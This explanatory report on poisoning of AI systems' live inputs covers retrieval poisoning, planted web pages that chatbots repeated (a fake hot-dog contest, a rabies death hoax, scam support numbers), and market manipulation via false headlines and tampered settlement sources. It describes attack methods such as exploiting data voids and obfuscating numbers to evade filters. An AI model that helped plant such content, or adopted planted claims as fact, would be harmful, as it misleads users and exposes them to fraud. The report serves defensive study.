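# Detecting data poisoning in live inputs to AI systems

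## What is a poisoned live input?

Many AI systems read *live input*, which is external data that they take in while in use, as opposed to the data their developers trained them on. For example, an assistant fetches web pages before it answers a question, and a monitoring service reads posts and reviews to estimate how people feel about a company. *Live-input poisoning* is planting false or coordinated material in a live source to shift the system's output. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 135 studies, treats this as the central problem of its field: an attacker who can change outside content does not need to touch the model or the prompt that the user sees.

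### One post, from source to decision

Suppose someone falsely claims on a public forum that the finance chief of a company called ACME resigned overnight. The forum is the source, and anyone with an account can post to it. A collection program copies the post, either by visiting the page on a schedule or by receiving new posts in bulk from a data vendor. Outsiders normally can't edit that program, but they hardly need to, because it copies whatever they post. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of attacks on automated traders, assumes that nobody checks such text for accuracy as it is collected.

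The copy then goes into a store. A question-answering system keeps an index, a searchable collection of passages, while a system that follows markets or public opinion more often keeps a feed, a list of items in order of arrival. *PIDP-Attack* (2026), a paper on attacks against searchable collections, lists three ways an outsider can get material into one, of which only the last looks like hacking: an automated channel that takes up new documents, a mechanism for open contributions, or a compromise of the software that builds the index. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example without hacking, in which an attacker edits Wikipedia pages because the operator fills the index from Wikipedia.

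Few systems pass their whole store to the model, so a selection step picks some items, such as the newest headlines about ACME or the passages closest to a user's question. An aggregation step combines them by joining them into one block of text or by averaging numbers computed from them. The model receives the result with the operator's instructions and produces an answer or an action, such as an order to sell ACME shares. Unless there is a break-in, only the operator can write to these later steps, but outsiders still influence selection through the wording and timing of the items they supply, and aggregation through the number of items.

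Most published attacks act at an earlier step than most published defences. Xu and colleagues sorted 64 attack studies and found that 42 act before retrieval, on the content or the store, compared with 4 of the 56 defence studies. These figures count papers, not incidents, but they mean that most published defences act only after the false text is in the store.

### False evidence, as opposed to bad training or hidden orders

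Live-input poisoning is easily confused with two better-known attacks. One is training-data poisoning, in which the attacker adds or alters examples used to train a model, and so changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an attack on a store of documents, which can change answers without retraining. An operator who finds a false document can delete it, and later answers will not draw on it unless the system has saved earlier answers, but a model that has learned from false data may have to be trained again.

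When a system keeps learning from what it reads, an attack can poison its live input and its training data at once. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes three such cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours of conversation. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family until the service misclassified that family.

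Prompt injection, the other related concept, is text that gives the model orders, such as to disregard its earlier instructions. NIST explains that it works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. It is usually called *indirect* prompt injection when the order is in a web page or document that the model reads, rather than in the user's own message.

The ACME post contains no order. It is a claim about the world, of exactly the kind that a news-reading trader exists to use, and a filter that searches for commands will find none in it. Wang and Saxena put the point in terms of a contract: the operator's policy is to treat news as evidence and act on it, and a plausible falsehood satisfies that policy where an injected command would have to override it. (In their tests the falsehoods also succeeded far more often than the commands.)

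Terminology is not settled and varies between papers. NIST classifies the poisoning of a document store as indirect prompt injection, which fits its scheme because both attacks require control over a resource that the model reads at runtime. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) classifies planted documents by what they do, separating those that serve as misleading evidence from those that carry instructions. This division is more useful for building a detector because the two kinds of document need different tests. An attacker can also combine false evidence with text injected by another route, as in *PIDP-Attack*, where the attack plants false passages in the store and appends an injection to the user's query.

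### How retrieval selects evidence

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question at hand. It lets a model use facts that are newer or more specialised than its training data. An encoder, itself a trained model, turns every passage in the index into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar matters get similar lists. When a question arrives, the encoder does the same to it. The system then computes how similar the question's embedding q is to each passage's embedding d, commonly with the cosine of the angle between them:

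cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system keeps the k passages with the highest values (*top-k retrieval*) and gives them to the model along with the question.

In a toy example with two numbers per embedding, the question is (0.8, 0.6) and three passages are (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The passages' cosines with the question are 0.96, 0.8 and 0.6, so with k = 2 only the first two reach the model.

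This calculation does not measure whether a passage is true. NIST illustrates RAG with a financial assistant that answers a question about ACME's net income from the company's results announcements. A forged announcement with a different figure would be about the same company and quarter, so it could score as high as the real one. The forgery would be a *planted document*, one placed in a searchable source so that a system will retrieve it and adopt its claim. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 225 combinations of document collection, retriever, query and target information in medical question answering, and found that planted documents stayed close enough to their target queries for accurate retrieval. For the attack to succeed, the model must also adopt the planted claim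 over whatever the other k − 1 passages contain.

### Sentiment scores and trading agents

A *sentiment score* is a number that summarises how favourable a set of texts is towards a company, product or person. A program rates each text, often on a scale from −1 (hostile) to +1 (enthusiastic). Older programs count approving and disapproving words, while newer ones use a trained classifier or a language model. The program then averages the ratings, sometimes giving more weight to recent texts or to authors with large audiences.

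If 40 genuine posts about ACME have an average rating of +0.20 and someone plants ten more rated −0.90 each, the new average is (8 − 9) / 50, or −0.02. The score has gone from mildly favourable to slightly negative. The planted posts need not contain any statement that a fact-checker could test. For example, "I am finished with this company" is an opinion.

A *trading agent* is a program, now often built on a language model, that turns market data and news into orders. Wang and Saxena define theirs as a function that receives, each trading day, a market snapshot (prices, volume and technical indicators such as moving averages) and a block of text from news, social media and analysts. It returns a decision to buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. Their main test agent is 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap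 OpenAI model. They argue that a small agent is suitable because the advantage from a piece of news decays within seconds to minutes, so a slower, more deliberate system would act too late. It is hard to know from outside whether real operators reason the same way. In 2026 the US broker Robinhood opened a trial that lets retail customers connect outside agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed.

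### Counting successes and errors

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 incoming items, and an attacker planted 100 of them. The counts here are invented for the arithmetic.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The *detection rate* is the share of planted items that the detector flags, here 90 / 100 = 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of genuine items that it flags, 198 / 9,900 = 2%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, 90 / 288, about 31%. Even with a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate, the detector raises more than two false alarms for every correct flag, because genuine items are so much more common than planted ones. If the attacker had planted 10 items instead of 100, the same two rates would give a precision of about 4%.

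The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attack changes the output as the study defines success. It cannot be calculated from this table, because it measures what happened to the output. For targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues count the cases in which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. Wang and Saxena use a looser test, counting any change in the agent's action or quantity, in either direction, from its decision without the planted item. Percentages from the two studies should not be presented side by side without noting this difference. To check that their test was not picking up noise, Wang and Saxena did 150 repeat runs with no planted item, and the agent's decision never changed.

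A low ASR is also easy to achieve, since a defence can bring it to zero by blocking all news, but that makes the system useless. Wang and Saxena therefore want defences compared by the ASR that remains at a fixed false-positive rate. They compute the false-positive rate over whole runs of the agent on genuine news, so a defence can incur a false positive by distorting a decision as well as by blocking it. A 90% detection rate also doesn't guarantee a 90% fall in successful attacks, because the 10% of planted items that go undetected may be the most persuasive.

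### What different attackers can do

The weakest attacker can post only one item. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker only slightly stronger, with an account on a public platform but no knowledge of the agent's model or instructions and no money to trade with. Lu and colleagues similarly limit an attacker of a document store to one planted document per targeted question. A lone poster cannot shift a large average by much, so the danger is to systems that act on a single striking report.

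An operator of many accounts or sites can shift an average, take up several of the k places in a retrieval result, or make a claim appear to have independent support, which a lone poster cannot. A single post can assert that several sources agree, and Wang and Saxena test text of that sort, but a system that counts distinct sources would still find only one. With a network of accounts, the same system would count one operator as several sources. But the network also risks detection, because its posts may share timing, wording or links that independent people would rarely share.

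Tampering with a trusted source takes more skill or luck. The attacker might take over a news agency's account, as happened to the Associated Press in 2013, or alter an official record or a price feed where it originates. One item may then be enough, and it will pass any check based only on who published it, because the operator has good reason to trust the source. Wang and Saxena do not test compromised news agencies, and they regard their results as a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

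### Coordination and falsity

A detector can look for signs that one party directed a set of items or for signs that an item is untrue, but these are separate properties. An investor who has bet against ACME might pay for 200 accounts to post about a product recall, each as if its owner had just come across the news. If the recall is real, every post may be accurate, but the posts still move the sentiment score. The invented resignation posted on the forum, by contrast, is false, but one person wrote it alone. False items can also appear without an attacker, since an honest reader can misread a company filing and strangers can repeat the mistake in good faith.

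A detector has to compare many items to find coordination. Whether an item is false depends on facts about the world, and Wang and Saxena argue that the wording of one report cannot settle it. A fabricated report of an executive's arrest can have the same vocabulary, structure and tone as a genuine one, and differ only in its truth value, which is "not a function of the text". Their argument covers only detectors that judge single items by content alone, before any verification. It does not apply to a detector that also uses *provenance* (verifiable information about who produced an item and how it reached the system) or *corroboration* (support from a source that did not copy the claim from the first one). Testing for coordination and testing for falsity do not replace each other, since a perfect test for coordination would still pass the forged resignation, and a perfect fact-checker would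 pass all 200 posts about the recall.

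## Do planted web pages change what AI assistants say?

Planted web pages can change what AI assistants say, and a single page has been enough. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had received a tip that people were changing the answers of ChatGPT and Google's AI tools just by publishing blog posts, and he wanted to see whether it was that easy.

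Germain's article ranked reporters by their results at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, a contest he had made up, and put himself first. Some of his rivals were fictional and others were real journalists who had given permission, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). He wrote the article in 20 minutes. Within a day, Google's Gemini chatbot, AI Overviews (the generated summaries above Google's search results) and OpenAI's ChatGPT repeated the ranking as fact, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026), a newsletter item of 24 February, reported that the trick still worked on AI Overviews after the BBC had published the story.

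Germain tested publicly used products on the open web, without special access. But he tested only one claim on one page, and Claude's result is hard to interpret. An assistant may avoid repeating a false claim because it never retrieved the page or because it retrieved the page and rejected the claim, and only the second would protect it the next time.

### Why an empty topic is cheap to fill

A *data void* is a question that little reliable text covers. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's search-trend data for Germain's topic is a flat line, which makes the topic easy to dominate. On a well-covered question, a planted page has to outrank genuine pages, and the model then has to adopt the planted claim over theirs. Germain's page had no genuine pages to outrank, and probably nothing else in the results contradicted it.

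An attacker can create a void by inventing an event, instead of having to find one. Newspapers don't print denials of contests that nobody has heard of, so a search for an invented contest mostly finds the attacker's own text. This can work even for a famous subject if the question is narrow enough. The web has a great deal of text about the US president, but until the summer of 2026 it presumably had very little on whether he had died of rabies. Fictional products have the same advantage in laboratory tests. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* describes a study in which about 13 planted words got a fictional product mentioned in 38% to 51% of answers once the system had retrieved them.

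Defenders can treat sparse search results as a warning sign. Before the model writes anything, an operator can count how many independent sites address the question, and have the system decline to answer or hedge when the count is very low. However, the system will also hedge on true but obscure matters, which are a large part of what people ask search engines about.

### The rabies hoax

The rabies example comes from r/poisonai, a group on the discussion site Reddit whose members post absurd claims as fact so that AI systems will pick them up. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). One of its claims is that blue whales are orange. A favourite story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies on 5 June 2026. Another post, which gave Vance's age as 205, claimed that Donald Trump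 died two days later because Vance had bitten him.

In late June, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers to searches, stated that both men had died of rabies. The answer cited a false article from an outlet called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page. RTVI's *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа* explains that the ABC report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies. It also describes the WKNA site as a fake that looks like a local broadcaster's, and says its operator fills it with AI-generated stories and has used screenshots from r/poisonai.

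Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* names Reddit as the source of the answer, but citations recorded elsewhere suggest the joke more likely reached Search Assist through the fake news site. The site's operator may have had no part in the campaign, since a program that turns popular posts into articles would have copied the story anyway. Either way, a claim that began on a joke forum now appeared to be supported by a news report and a second link. DuckDuckGo states in its help pages that Search Assist answers link to one or two sources, which leaves little chance of showing the reader a contradiction.

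The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an incident entry with AI-generated text, attributes the error to poisoned training data. Live input is a better explanation, because the supposed deaths were less than three weeks old and DuckDuckGo's Search Assist writes its answers from pages it finds on the web.

Gândul's *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit* reports that the AI assistant in the Brave browser also repeated the hoax, but other models correctly called the story false. Members of the group posted mock complaints about those models, and RTVI quotes one who professed outrage that Google's AI treated the tragedy as made up or satirical. It isn't clear whether Google's system ranked its sources better or whether the model recognised a joke. The difference matters because an attacker who wants to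 be believed will leave out absurd details, such as the claim that the vice president was 205, that could reveal a joke.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

States, or people working for them, plant some of these pages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has audited chatbots for Russian propaganda since July 2024. Lawfare reports that in the first audit, the ten leading models repeated false stories from an influence operation known as Storm-1516 in 31.75% of cases. The models treated sites with names like "Boston Times" as real local papers.

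NewsGuard then turned to Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that republish claims in great volume and attract few human readers. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* relays NewsGuard's view that the network is an example of hostile actors manipulating chatbots. Critics of such networks call the practice "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with content so that language models absorb it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this explanation in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Harvard Misinformation Review, 2025), attributing chatbots' citations of the network to data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources.

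| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 prompts, some general and some very specific |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers citing a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The audits disagree much more about how often chatbots repeat false claims than about how often they cite the Pravda network. The prompts probably explain much of this gap. NewsGuard presented each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Two thirds of its prompts therefore pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood. This fairly tests whether a chatbot will help a propagandist, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would see false claims repeated. A repeated claim also may not have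 come from Pravda, because the network mostly copies stories that circulate elsewhere.

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful flooding would make the network appear in answers to broad questions as well as narrow ones. Instead, the citations clustered on narrow questions that mainstream outlets had hardly covered, such as alleged NATO facilities in particular Ukrainian towns. Most of the answers that cited the network also disputed its claims. This is decent evidence against volume alone having changed what the models had learned. But it comes from hundreds of answers to only 13 prompts, which tell us much less than the same number of answers to hundreds of different prompts. NewsGuard's audit, which tested 15 claims, has the same weakness. Both audits also tested models that their makers have since replaced.

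For a defender, data voids and manipulation are hardly alternatives, though the study presents them that way. Kremlin talking points appear on an empty topic only because someone published them there, and a network that covers thousands of obscure subjects will be the only publisher on some of them, whether or not its operators planned it. If Alyukov and colleagues are right, a defender should worry less about the network's millions of articles than about the few questions on which it is the only publisher.

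### False support numbers

Scammers also publish false customer-service contacts for AI systems to find. Three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described one such campaign in September 2026 and named it Dark Sourcery. Simon is vice-president of research at Vigilance Security, a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, the researchers' detection system found active attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, with thousands of new posts a day on social networks and on government and university websites. Someone who asks an AI assistant about a cancelled flight gets a plausible phone number and reaches a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the official rate. Scammers put emojis and unusual characters into the numbers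 to get past filters, so a filter has to convert these to plain digits before it compares a number with the official one.

Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that when the researchers rang some of the numbers, the people who answered offered help with a booking or a bank account and could then ask for card details. Nobody knows how many people have lost money. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* cautions that 374 is the company's own count, not an independent one. It also counts the brands that scammers targeted. The share of assistants' answers that contained a false phone number would measure harm much better.

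Other investigators have found the same technique. In *Dial F for Fraud*, Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, describes an AI Overview that took a scammer's phone number from planted PDF files and presented it as a key contact alongside legitimate advice. The scammers were targeting people who wanted to report a fraud. According to Gizmodo, the security company Aurascape had earlier reported false numbers in AI Overviews and in Perplexity, an AI search service.

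In April 2026, Microsoft found that chatbots had given users links to sites that attackers controlled, according to Help Net Security's *AI chatbot recommendations lure users to cryptojacking malware sites* (2026). The sites imitated popular hardware utilities, and their downloads installed programs that mine cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. Microsoft said it had inferred the pattern from correlated data, including traffic records that pointed to chatbots as a possible route.

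Chatbots sometimes give wrong addresses even when nobody has attacked them. In an older test, the security company Netcraft asked models of the GPT-4.1 family for the login pages of 50 brands, and 34% of the domains they gave did not belong to the brand, according to Help Net Security's *You can’t trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages*. Most of those domains were unregistered or inactive, which suggests that the models made them up. A wrong contact in an answer is therefore weak evidence of poisoning until someone traces it to a planted page.

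### What the companies did about it

Google changed its spam policy on 15 May 2026, three months after the hot-dog article. The policy had defined spam as web content designed to deceive users or manipulate search systems ["in order to rank highly"]. It now refers to techniques for getting content featured prominently, and gives ["attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search"] as an example. Sites that break the policy may rank lower in the results or not appear at all. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the update added no new rules and only clarified that the existing ones apply to generated answers.

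Those rules probably would not catch another hot-dog article. The practices Google lists mostly involve volume, concealment or abuse of someone else's site, such as mass-produced pages, hidden text and hacked content. Germain wrote one visible page on his own website. It fits the general definition only because he meant to manipulate the answers, and a program cannot detect that intent from the page. The policy does not list falsehood in itself as a violation. Its wording also covers only Google Search, so it may not apply to the separate Gemini chatbot.

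Dark Sourcery is a better fit, at least where scammers mass-produce pages or exploit a security flaw to post on someone else's site. But according to the same document, Google generally presumes a new page is as good as the rest of its domain. This is reasonable for an honest university website, and it may be part of why scammers want to post on one.

When the Dark Sourcery researchers reported their findings, Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was out of scope for its vulnerability reward programme, Globes reports. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because answers vary from one query to the next. Most of the impersonated companies that responded said that nobody had breached their systems, so the problem was not theirs to fix. On scam numbers more generally, Google's press office has said that its anti-spam protections effectively keep scams out of AI Overviews,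 according to ITZine's *Google вывел мошеннические номера в результатах поиска*.

DuckDuckGo conceded that its feature had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the answer and promised updates. Brave replied that search engines and AI systems are not oracles of truth, and that results can reflect fabricated articles until the context becomes clear. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is clearly satire. That policy is defensible for human readers, but it means AI developers can't rely on Reddit to remove false posts that people would recognise as jokes.

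### How often attempts fail, and how long they last

Almost all of these cases became public because they worked, so they cannot give a failure rate. The r/poisonai group's record is a rough hint, since its members have pushed many falsehoods since January and these reports connect only the rabies story to wrong answers in a search product. Germain, by contrast, succeeded on his first try with three of the four systems named in the coverage, on a topic where he had no competition. Commercial attempts are probably far more numerous than the group's or Germain's. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking forum said that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had been covertly spamming the forum so that chatbots would pick up their posts. There is no public tally of how often this works.

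OpenAI's reply about reproducibility raises a real measurement problem, but it doesn't show that there was no attack. Suppose an assistant gives a scammer's number in 2% of its answers to a question. An investigator who asks 20 times has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of never seeing the number, and would need to ask about 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet if the question were asked a million times, the number would appear in about 20,000 answers. Failing to reproduce the answer in a few attempts is therefore almost no evidence against an attack, and a single screenshot doesn't show how often the answer appears.

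How long a false answer lasts is just as uncertain. DuckDuckGo's false answer was still live more than two weeks after the supposed deaths, and the company corrected it once the error had become public. A scam number that nobody reports could last much longer. Globes reports that AI systems continue to use copies on archive sites after the original posts have gone, so an operator who deletes a planted page should also search for its copies. Press coverage also complicates measurement, because each article that exposes a hoax adds reliable text on a subject that had little, which makes the hoax harder to repeat.

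In a proper study, researchers would plant many harmless false claims, some on topics with little web coverage and some on well-covered topics, and tell nobody until the study was over. They would ask several assistants the same questions every day and record whether each answer cited the planted page and whether it stated the claim as true. They would then delete the pages and keep asking until the claims stopped appearing.

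## How does an attack on a market differ from an attack on the model?

Germain only wanted to change a chatbot's answer, so his hot-dog page succeeded as soon as a chatbot repeated it. His experiment was a *model-aimed attack*, which aims to change what an AI system says or does. The scammers behind Dark Sourcery wanted money, but they too had to change the answer, because a traveller had to read the false phone number and call it. A *market-aimed attack* aims to move a price or win a bet. The money comes from other traders, and the attacker has no reason to care whether he has fooled people, programs or both. An AI system may be misled only because it happens to read the same feed as everyone else.

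The false post about ACME's finance chief could be an attack on the market or on the model. Someone who has sold ACME shares short (borrowed and sold them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply) wants the price to fall for long enough to buy. A competitor might post the same sentence so that purchasing managers who ask an assistant about ACME read that it is in trouble. Because the wording would be identical, an investigator needs evidence from outside the text to tell the two apart, mostly about who stood to gain and when.

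### Two false headlines

On 23 April 2013, at about 1:07 p.m. New York time, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post "Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the large US companies in the S&P 500 index lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. Prices recovered within minutes of denials of the report.

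This is the standard example of a text moving a market, but it is less clear that the hackers were targeting the market. They supported Syria's government and had taken over other news organisations' accounts for publicity. Nobody has publicly shown that they had bet on a fall. If they hadn't, they gained only attention from the $136 billion drop, although anyone who sold near the bottom lost money to whoever bought.

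The false tariff headline of 7 April 2025 may have had no attacker. US shares were falling after President Trump had announced tariffs on imports from most of the world. That morning a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's chief economic advisers, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause, and Hassett replied that the president would decide. Shortly after 10 a.m., posts on X falsely claimed Hassett had said that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. The TV channel CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters ran it based on CNBC's report. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7% earlier in the day, was briefly up 3.4%. The White House called the report fake news, and prices fell back the same morning. The press estimated that shares had gained and then lost more than $2 trillion in value.

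A garbled interview and a race to publish are enough to explain the headline, though someone could have invented it for profit. A program that counted outlets would have found several sources for the claim, but each had taken it from the one before. The claim was also hard to check. Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries two days later, excluding China, but the report on 7 April that Hassett had said a pause was under consideration was plainly false.

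On both days, prices moved sharply and then returned. The reversal is good evidence that traders had acted on something false, but no evidence of intent.

### A thermometer that settled a bet

Polymarket is a prediction market, a site where users trade contracts on future events. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and names a settlement source, the outside record that determines who gets paid. An attacker who can change that record wins the bet even if nobody believes the altered record. In April 2026, Polymarket's contracts on the daily high temperature in Paris settled on one automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The station belongs to Météo-France, the national forecasting service.

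In the early evening of 6 April, the temperature there jumped by about four degrees in 12 minutes and fell back five minutes later, according to Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026*. One user won between $14,000 and $16,500, though reports differ on the sum and on whether the winning temperature was 21°C or 22°C.

On 15 April, the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, drifted down to 16.9°C and then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity fell sharply, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). A heater would have this effect, because warming air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's high.

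Τα Νέα's *Polymarket* (2026) adds that Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses blockchain records, found a trader who had taken such a position shortly before the spike and made 180 times the stake. If this was the same trader, the stake was about $120. A win like this can happen by chance. If a site ran 30 such contracts a day and one bettor in each took a fair 180-to-1 bet, one of them would win about every six days. Chance is a poor explanation in Paris because the same sensor spiked twice in nine days, neighbouring stations recorded nothing similar, and the first payout went to an account only a few days old. Betting on each of the two contracts was also more than double the usual volume for Paris, though some of it may have come after the spikes, from traders who had noticed the odd reading.

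The sensor would have been easy to reach. Clubic, citing *Le Monde*, describes a fence one metre high beside a public road, with no surveillance camera covering the area. Weather enthusiasts suggested that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim, 2026) notes that nobody had confirmed the cause.

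Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data-processing system, an offence that carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000. In April, Clubic reported that no arrests had been made. CommentCaMarche's *C'est terminé pour Polymarket* dates the opening of an investigation to 4 May 2026. In July, Open's *Stangata su Polymarket, anche la Francia blocca la piattaforma di scommesse* (2026) still described the tampering as something Paris prosecutors strongly suspected. On 16 July, the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. Its reasons included the thermometer case, the lack of a French licence and the lack of proper identity checks. The regulator had been pursuing the site since November 2024.

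By then, Τα Νέα reports, Polymarket had moved the Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. It made the change on 19 April without announcing it or reversing the payouts. The move replaced a suspect sensor, but the contracts still depended on a single one. In August, Polymarket's US rival Kalshi announced that it would use data from The Weather Company to verify some of its weather contracts. Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) presents the deal as a way to strengthen settlement data. The deal may be unrelated to the Paris case, and another company's data helps only if it comes from instruments that an intruder hasn't also tampered with. The temptation to tamper is growing in any case. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi's climate and weather contracts are on pace for $1.1 billion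 of trading a year.

The settlement rule probably mattered as much as the fence. A contract on the day's maximum depends on a single reading, which a short burst of heat can easily change. Had the contract settled on the highest hourly average, 12 minutes at the full five extra degrees would have raised the average for an hour at 16.9°C to only 17.9°C, probably less than the afternoon's average. Raising that hourly average to 20°C would have taken about 37 minutes of heating.

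If someone did heat the sensor, they probably only wanted to change how the contract settled. But pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the same readings, and any automated forecast that used the station's data would have included the spikes. Omni's *Experter varnar*, which points to an *MIT Technology Review* article, links the rising risk of weather-data sabotage to both prediction markets and the move towards AI forecasting.

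### Pushing the price that settles a contract

When a contract settles on a market price, an attacker can change that price by trading. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) argue in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that some traders took a position in the contract and then, in the last seconds, bought or sold enough Bitcoin to make it settle in their favor. Such a trader may lose a little on the Bitcoin but gains more on the contract.

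The official price came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. This gave limited protection because traders who profit from price gaps keep the price on Binance, the largest exchange, within a few hundredths of a percent of the combined price. Enough buying or selling on Binance can therefore also move the combined price.

The authors' model shows when a push is worth making. Let V be the market's closing estimate of Bitcoin's value, measured from the level at which the contract switches from losing to winning, and let ε be the size of the random noise in the settlement price. The contract's expected payoff in dollars is

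- 0 if V ≤ −ε
- ½ + V/(2ε) if −ε < V < ε
- 1 if V ≥ ε

With ε = $2, a push that moves V from −$1 to +$1 raises the expected payoff from 25 cents to 75 cents. A push of the same size from −$10 to −$8 does not change the expected payoff. Manipulation should therefore concentrate in windows where the result is close.

The trading records fit this. After the launch, the imbalance between purchases and sales on Binance in the last ten seconds of a window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows with nearly even odds as in the others. In those nearly even windows, about a quarter of the price move reversed within ten seconds.

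The next comparison covers the tenth of windows, about 1,600, in which late trading was most lopsided by each window's own standards. A side with at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time when a late push went against it.

That 34% is weaker evidence than it seems. Heavy selling lowers a price whatever the seller's motive, so traders reacting to genuine news in the last seconds would also overturn some favourites. And three quarters of the move in the close windows had not reversed after ten seconds. The paper does give good reasons to doubt another innocent explanation, that dealers who had sold the contracts were hedging by trading Bitcoin. A dealer has almost nothing left to hedge once one side is nearly certain to win, and would normally build up a hedge gradually instead of in a burst at the end.

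Comparisons between settlement rules are more persuasive. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same kind of price, but late order flow at its closes rose by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal. In August 2026, weeks after the press reported the study, Polymarket began to settle on an average price, and from 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds. A push confined to the last ten seconds could then move the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The suspicious pattern largely disappeared, even though genuine news would have kept arriving in those seconds under either rule.

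Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, which also makes it possible to work out who won. The paper classifies 821 of roughly 243,000 wallets (accounts identified by a code instead of a name) as manipulators. These wallets made $8.2 million in the suspect windows over two months and broke even in the other windows. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the suspect windows. But the classification is based on profits, because nobody observed the traders' intentions, so it will include some wallets that were merely lucky. The same method picks out 921 wallets that made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the rule changed and only $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Part of that drop would have happened even without the rule change, because some of the wallets had merely been lucky before it.

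### Signs that separate the two

The entries in this table are tendencies, and a single case may match only some of them.

| | Market-aimed attack | Model-aimed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Traders, human or automated, or the rule that settles a bet | People who ask an AI system a question, or a system that acts on its output |
| How long the effect must last | Until the attacker has traded or the bet has settled, often seconds or minutes | Until the right person asks, which may take weeks |
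| Breadth of distribution | A feed that many traders watch, or one settlement source | Pages that a search will find for particular questions, with few human readers |
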